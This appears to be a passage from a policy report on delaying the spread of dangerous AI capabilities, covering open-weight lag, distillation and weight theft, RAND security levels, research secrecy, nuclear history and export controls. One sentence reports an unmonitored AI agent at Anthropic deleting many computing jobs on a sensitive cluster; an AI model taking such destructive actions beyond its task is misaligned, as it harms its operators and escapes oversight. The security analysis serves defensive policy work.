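| 3 | Older estimate, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 6.3 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 3.9 |
| 10 | Best guess of Epoch AI | 3.0 |
| 20 | Forecast from MIRI | 2.3 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.8 |

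These estimates of k cover only compute, but the actor pays in dollars. If the compute a dollar buys also grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, a k of 3 becomes 3.9 and the wait shrinks from 6.3 years to 5.1. However, C should include more than the final training run, because developers also spend heavily on experiments and need skilled staff. A group with $1 million may lack both the people and the experience to use it well.

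Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, cutting a group's budget delays it only a little. If governments cut the budget by 90%, the wait would grow by about two years at k = 3 and only one year at k = 10. Lowering k from 10 to 3 would more than double the wait. This is a reason to protect research methods as well as chips, although nobody has shown that secrecy could slow progress by that much.

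### How far behind the followers are

The formula assumes that each actor must train its own model. In practice, a well-funded follower develops the capability first, and if it publishes its model's weights, the group with $1 million has the capability the same day. For most potential misusers, the relevant delay is therefore the lag between the frontier and the best open-weight model, which most measurements made in 2026 put at four to eight months.

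Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April, was about eight months behind. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

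Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. The lag may have stopped shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October 2026.

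Test scores probably make open models look somewhat closer to the leading models than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the questions were public but by eight to ten months where they were private. Still, the newest open-weight models are useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for anything of economic value, whereas Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

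Leaders can easily overestimate their margin. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and trail at serious hacking. But CAISI found that Kimi K3 was also better than GLM-5.2 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

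The lag is short only because some companies choose to publish their models' weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases. If the few companies able to build near-frontier models all stopped publishing their most dangerous ones, the wait for a small group could lengthen from months back to the years that the formula gives. No agreement could achieve this without China, where many of the leading open-weight developers are based.

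### Distillation, theft and release

The followers keep up on much smaller budgets. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. This is partly because repeating a discovery is easier than making it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the leaders can copy too.

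Distillation helps the followers more. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, while MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion from Claude.

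Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill. But when DeepSeek distilled R1 into a very small model, the copy's score fell only from 97% to 84% on one set of mathematics problems but from 80% to 29% on a harder set. The follower also still has to do a lot of its own training by trial and error, and it can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself.

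If distillation cuts the cost by a factor of d, it shortens the wait by ln(d)/ln(k) years. A fivefold saving takes off about a year and a half at k = 3, or eight months at k = 10. At k = 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need a year to catch up, and a threefold saving from distillation would reduce that to six months. This is about the lag measured in tests, though other combinations of numbers would fit equally well. More worryingly, misuse often requires only a narrow skill, and distillation saves the most on narrow skills.

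Theft and open release make the formula irrelevant, because whoever has the weights needs only the few chips that run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a figure of 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training one. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ordinary chips are soon enough, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

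An agreement delays the spread of a dangerous capability only until someone else obtains it, by whatever route. Another group might need six years to train its own model with the capability, but if a thief takes the weights after three months, the delay is three months. Governments can't undo the theft by ordering the original developer to delete the model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

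### Toner's argument for adapting instead

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that if restrictions can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps governments should plan for when the delay ends. She was responding to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She agrees that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but she objects to making indefinite denial of access the main response.

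Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Governments can monitor the most advanced systems by concentrating on a few enormous computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive. To stop novices from engineering smallpox, however, they would have to restrict one level of ability forever while the cost of reaching it falls sharply. Toner asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less uranium each year. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective as inspectors went from watching enrichment plants to eventually watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

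Toner would treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power and water companies secure their systems. They could also lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier or temporarily slowing their spread. She favours keeping the newest models private at first.

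Others had reached similar conclusions. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* emphasises how much nuclear nonproliferation has required, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

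The main difficulty for Toner's argument is that some capabilities may have no adequate defence. A software company can fix a flaw and send the correction to millions of computers, but people facing a new disease have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade the public to take it. Meanwhile, someone with a capable model could be designing the next disease. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptation too hard. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

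Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability also helps even if nobody uses the extra time well. If a defence takes five years to build and the capability spreads after two, the public is exposed for three years, and each additional year of delay shortens that period by a year. Even if no defence ever arrives, a year's delay means a year without attacks of that kind. These gains have to be weighed against the cures and other benefits that restrictions delay, and the surveillance needed to enforce them.

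Toner's argument counts against promising permanent containment, but much less against an agreement that delays a capability's spread. Barnett starts from nearly the same facts but concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe, because containing a finished one would require them to monitor even small groups of chips. Whether Toner or Barnett is right about a particular capability depends mostly on whether people can build a defence against it before it spreads.

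### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking was an early test. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that defenders had only a short time before similar abilities might become available without the same safeguards. With a lag of four to seven months, that would have happened between August and November, though AISI cautioned that the lag might not hold for advances this large.

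In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The timing fits the prediction, but the report doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models. Attackers who used resold access also didn't need to wait for anyone to publish weights.

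The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Toner's view that adaptation can work. But many victims evidently hadn't adopted defences that already existed, which gives less reason to think people will adapt in time.

Defenders may now have to deliver software fixes sooner, as a test of the Firefox web browser shows. Programmers who correct a flaw in Firefox often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such corrections, for six releases of the browser, to attacks that need only one click from the user and cost roughly $1,000 each. The delay was safe enough when attackers needed skilled people, but it no longer is. A fairly simple remedy is for developers to shorten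 it.

All of this concerns a field in which defenders can repair the thing under attack, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons, where they mostly can't.

### What an agreement should control, and how its limits would move

An agreement will achieve most where few actors have a capability, its misuse would be disastrous, and a defence will take years to develop. Everyday hacking is a poor candidate because models that can do it are already public and can't be recalled, and better security works against it. Expert help with engineering pathogens is a much better candidate, provided governments use the delay to prepare vaccines, screening and protective equipment.

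AI that can automate AI research is probably the best candidate, because it could make every other control expire sooner. Barnett points out that running such a model could speed up algorithmic progress without another large training run. If it raised k from 10 to 50, the three-year wait in the earlier example would drop to less than two years.

Any limit written in FLOP would have to fall over time to keep blocking the same capability. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, or to 10¹⁹ if they improved tenfold a year. A graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so a single card could reach the limit with a year of computing after a little over five years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one. Inspectors would also need to monitor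 smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett says that control based on compute stops being feasible at some point.

An agreement meant to last longer would also have to slow the improvement in methods. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on AI research. The limit on training might also help a little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the largest efficiency gains appear only in very large runs. If so, banning those runs would prevent some of the gains.

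Negotiators would also need a margin for error. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Negotiators would do better to set the first limit well below the level they fear and give a technical body the power to lower it every year. Under an amendment procedure as slow as the NPT's, the limit could be obsolete before members agreed on a new one.

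## Securing model weights and research secrets

How long an agreement can delay a capability's spread depends partly on how well developers guard their models. Developers can probably keep most criminals from stealing their weights, but apparently none could yet stop the most capable governments. Unpublished methods are harder to protect than weights because a person can memorize them. The United States guarded its nuclear secrets much more strictly than any AI company guards its own, but the Soviet Union still tested a copy of an American bomb four years after the first nuclear explosion.

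### Five security levels for model weights

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels according to the type of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
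| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, prompt software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, monitoring for insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
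| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, defenders assume the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. Staff therefore use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

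At SL4, engineers no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The experts strongly favoured it, though it wasn't ready for routine use in 2024.

Model weights are large files, so engineers can slow their theft by capping how fast data leaves the system that stores them. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte takes about 93 days, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. But the cap must be high enough for the model's answers to reach paying customers. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could set a useful cap without hurting legitimate work, while others thought caps were both ineffective and very harmful to that work.

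The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. So if a company says it has reached SL4, outsiders learn which precautions it has taken, but not how reliably they keep out a foreign intelligence service.

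RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time because some of the equipment didn't exist and nobody knew how to serve customers over the internet from a system that secure. Companies would probably also need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### What the laboratories have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are partly intended to prevent theft of the model's weights. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 therefore requires less protection than RAND's SL3.

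These exclusions still applied in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is summarizes the company's document. Anthropic aims to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit several unknown software flaws together. Its ten main controls include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly renewal of powerful logins. Six of the ten have caveats, but Anthropic has redacted the caveats and does not identify the six controls.

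Publishing the caveats could help thieves, but if the caveats are withheld, outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is. Governments in an agreement would have the same difficulty judging security at one another's laboratories.

Other companies reveal less about where they stand. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends roughly SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company says such measures do much less good if other developers don't adopt them, which is one argument for an agreement. *Security*, an undated talk on data centres from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but notes that no laboratory says so publicly.

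Anthropic expects securing model weights and research secrets to get harder because developers keep adding computing sites with uneven security, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defences. When explaining the latest version of its safety policy, the company also acknowledged that some of the countermeasures it had envisaged against state-level actors would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone.

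Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the security needed to stop those states. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from leading laboratories. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

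Under the draft, a company would keep its weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connections. Only approved code could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other defences failed, and staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted storage devices. These rules might prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centres. Developers would also need chips with security features that current chips lack and that would take manufacturers years to develop.

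This kind of isolation makes the most sense for a laboratory close to automating AI research, which is the draft's main case. Such a laboratory would get more of a model's value from internal use than from selling access, so it would lose less by disconnecting the model.

SL3 would help a lot to keep weights from terrorists. But small hostile states, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want to exclude, can have very capable hackers. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Stopping such an attacker requires at least SL4.

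An agreement would need SL5 security to keep the great powers from stealing model weights and research secrets, or a promise from each government not to steal them. Such promises have a mixed record. In 2015 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, which China denied.

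AI agents inside a laboratory are now a security problem too. According to ai.rud.is, an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company found out only because the jobs were missing.

### Why research secrets are harder to hold

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to unpublished methods for training models, improving them after training and running them more cheaply. It draws on a workshop and interviews with security and AI experts.

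Many valuable methods can be described in a few words. Workshop participants thought the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party. A data cap that makes a terabyte of weights take three months to transfer still lets a page of notes through in well under a second. The value of a method also seems to have little to do with how easy it is to protect, so a company can't just secure its few most valuable methods.

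Many employees also need to know the methods. A researcher can use a model without being able to copy its weights, but can't improve a training method without understanding it. Engineers need the details to implement the method, so those details end up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts worried most about people, including employees who innocently say too much at a conference. They thought even amateur attackers could exploit some of the weaknesses, because these come from human error and poor procedures.

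Outsiders may also discover a method for themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A small group could afford that, and governments could hardly detect it. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a rival that learns which ideas the leader uses avoids a lot of expensive testing.

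A stolen method can be more valuable than a stolen model because it improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A company that had stolen the technique before it was published could have made each of its later models much more useful. A thief without enough chips, data and engineers gains less, but can sell the method to someone who has them.

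Research secrets can keep their value for anywhere from weeks to years, which affects how much protection makes sense. If competitors will probably find a technique within a month, it isn't worth restricting hundreds of researchers to protect it. Restrictions are easier to justify for a method that would let many small groups turn a public model into a dangerous one, particularly if the method needs little computing power.

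### Compartments, vetting, publication and departures

Experts agreed that the main defence is to divide secrets into compartments, so that no single insider can take them all. RAND describes five levels of security for methods. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal membership lists, code words and monitoring of what passes between groups. The fourth uses encryption to separate the groups, and at the fifth nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

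OpenAI had adopted some of these restrictions by 2025. According to the Financial Times, employees working on its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had also joined the project. Such rules slow research, because advances often come from combining ideas from different teams. They can also interfere with safety work, since a researcher who sees only one part of a system may miss a danger that comes from how the parts interact.

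Secrecy created a safety risk in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders told staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant as little as possible. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the staff didn't know water could make much smaller amounts of enriched uranium dangerous, and planned to store the uranium unsafely. He had to get permission to explain the physics before the engineers could redesign the plant. An AI company that hides a model's training methods from its safety team could make a similar mistake.

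Vetting guards against insiders who are working for someone else. At RAND's third security level for methods, companies screen new employees and watch for unusual behaviour on their computers. At the fourth, they also ask about employees' relationships and restrict foreign travel. The fifth involves government-style clearances, an end to remote work and possibly living quarters on site. The SL5 draft has five tiers of vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people thoroughly enough without government help.

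These checks would make recruitment slower and harder. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, which would shut out many of the laboratories' foreign researchers. Some of them would probably work for competitors abroad and take what they know with them. Constant monitoring may also discourage staff from talking to academics or journalists, even about matters that aren't secret.

Limits on publication harm outsiders more than the company that imposes them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. One person told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers and said it gave other companies time to fix flaws before it published them. Outsiders who can't read the drafts can't tell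 whether a company is withholding research to protect the public or to protect its own interests.

Some research makes models both safer and more capable, which complicates the compromise of publishing safety research while withholding methods that increase capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI behave as people want, and it became central to making chatbots commercially useful. A rule that withheld everything with commercial value would have kept this important safety technique from other developers, but a broad exemption for safety research would have released one of the most valuable methods in the field. An agreement would probably need reviewers, including safety researchers, to decide case by case.

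Departing employees still remember research secrets after a company takes back their devices and revokes their passwords. RAND recommends exit procedures starting at its second security level and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment starting at its third. The SL5 draft adds post-employment restrictions for people with the most sensitive access. California, where many leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. A company there can prohibit a former employee from disclosing a method, but it can hardly prove that the person isn't using what they remember.

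Exit rules can also silence criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the requirement and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. RAND's security levels include protection for whistleblowers from the second level upward. A nonproliferation agreement would depend on whistleblowers to report violations, so it would need to define secrets narrowly and specify whom an employee may always tell.

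RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile, though most on both sides accepted that they would improve security and be very costly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. That seems a sensible starting point for most research, with stricter rules for the few methods that could help someone cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. Some analysts also think better security could intensify a race.

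### Leaks, thefts and disputed copying

In the best-known losses of weights, companies had given outsiders copies they could no longer control. Foreign intelligence services weren't involved. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral.

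Methods have leaked too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. If companies in an agreement handled break-ins this way, other members might never learn that a secret had spread.

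In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Prosecutors said he took thousands of pages while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. His lawyers argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access shows why it matters to restrict secrets to the employees who need them.

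In a smaller incident in April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, people working for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights. A company's security therefore also depends on its suppliers.

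Companies disagree more about distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model that September, DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged, however, that the web pages used to train the underlying model included text written by those models. Both accounts could be partly right, since a developer can train on a rival's outputs without deliberately collecting them.

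In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect exchanges with its models. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI considers 4 billion tokens enough to distil R1. To supply that many, DeepSeek's exchanges would have needed to average about 27,000 tokens each, compared with about 300 for MiniMax's. Distillation is therefore a plausible explanation for much of MiniMax's progress but a weak one for DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek wanted only a few narrow skills.

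People also disagree about whether this counts as theft. The fraudulent accounts broke Anthropic's terms of use, but the collectors took answers the company sells rather than its files. Critics add that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. An agreement would need its own rule on such copying, because a dangerous skill spreads the same way whether or not a court calls the copying theft.

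Distillation has continued with newer models. Of the notable misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026, only one involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation. The company now shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning that users see, so that a model trained on it learns less. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced what a second model learned about programming and hacking, with mixed results in biology. Anthropic doesn't yet consider the defence highly robust. If it works, people who can no longer copy a model from its answers will have more reason to steal its weights.

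### What secrecy about fission achieved

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading before any government tried to. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Early the next year, in New York, Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results on whether splitting uranium released extra neutrons, which could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay a paper. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements in March and April 1939, and Szilard's campaign collapsed. Within days of the April paper, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

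In 1940 a second attempt at secrecy went better. American scientists set up a committee to review papers on uranium before publication, and journals held many of them back. Fermi also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and built their programme around heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since some German scientists had noticed the impurities, and their programme also lacked money and political support.

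Researchers can give away a secret when they stop publishing about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. AI researchers could draw similar conclusions if a company that used to publish freely suddenly stopped writing about one subject.

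Szilard failed the first time because a single group refused, even though few laboratories could do the work. The second attempt was helped by wartime conditions and by a review committee that most American physicists respected. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, and many work for competing companies, so voluntary restraint would be harder to organise.

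After the war, the United States replaced voluntary secrecy with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power until officials chose to release it. This is known as the "born secret" rule, because it covers an idea from the moment anyone has it, even if a private person works it out from public sources. The law also cut off Britain, which had helped build the bomb. This delayed Britain but did not persuade it to give up, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

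The rule was hard to enforce against publishers. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had assembled largely from public material. Officials dropped the case after newspapers published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. A comparable law for AI would probably face stronger objections because it would cover far more people and far more ordinary research.

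Spies had already got around wartime secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom British security had cleared, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check their reports against each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had wanted to limit each scientist to the information needed for his or her own work, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that its scientists discuss their problems freely. That openness probably sped up work on the bomb, but it also helped the spies.

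In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. Soviet scientists could have designed one themselves, and their progress depended heavily on getting enough uranium. Perfect secrecy would therefore have delayed the first Soviet test until about 1951. For AI, this suggests that secrecy about methods works best alongside controls on chips, though the loss of a finished model could save a rival much more time than Klaus Fuchs's reports saved the Soviets.

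### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies have made a decision somewhat like the one Szilard wanted. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and exact timelines, and have tightened security around their most capable models. They say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public.

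In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk.

The December secret will be of little use to an attacker once everyone has switched to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives people time to put this known defence in place, which is how Toner thinks governments should use any such delay. Szilard couldn't offer anything similar, because there was no defence against an atomic bomb.

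Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies point out that there are also laboratories outside the United States. They also alerted rivals to the weaknesses by announcing them. But they could hardly have persuaded people to replace their encryption without saying that something was wrong with it. Announcing the problem while withholding the method seems a reasonable compromise.

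But secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are or suggesting cheaper repairs, so users have to trust two companies and one government. An international agreement would have to settle which governments hear about such a finding first, because an intelligence agency could use a flaw against other countries before their engineers had repaired it.

### Export controls in the United States and China

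The US government briefly tried to control weights through export law. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive these weights fairly easily, but officials would normally refuse licences for others.

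The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public, and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This made sense, because a government gains nothing by restricting a model when foreigners can already download it or a better one. But it meant that any company in the world could weaken the control by publishing the weights of a more capable model.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the control on weights was never tested. The administration said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Most of those countries had no part in negotiating the limits they would have faced on American technology, a weakness an agreement could avoid.

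On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

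The exemption for online access lets foreigners benefit from a Chinese model without getting its weights, but they can still distill it. Public technology is also exempt, which is hard to avoid but makes the decision to publish critical.

The Chinese draft may influence that decision more than the American rule did. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports without exempting all of them. Depending on the final text, officials might then be able to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Since many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, that power could matter more to an agreement than anything the United States does about its own closed models. China has not promised to block dangerous releases, and its companies gain customers and influence abroad by publishing weights.

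## Why sharing benefits could weaken the incentive to race

A share of AI's benefits might give countries that are behind a reason to stop trying to catch up. Better security helps the leader keep its advantage but doesn't give them that reason. Researchers have studied benefit sharing mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They make up most of the numbers in their models, so the models can show which conditions matter for a deal but not whether real governments meet them.

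### How rivalry makes developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

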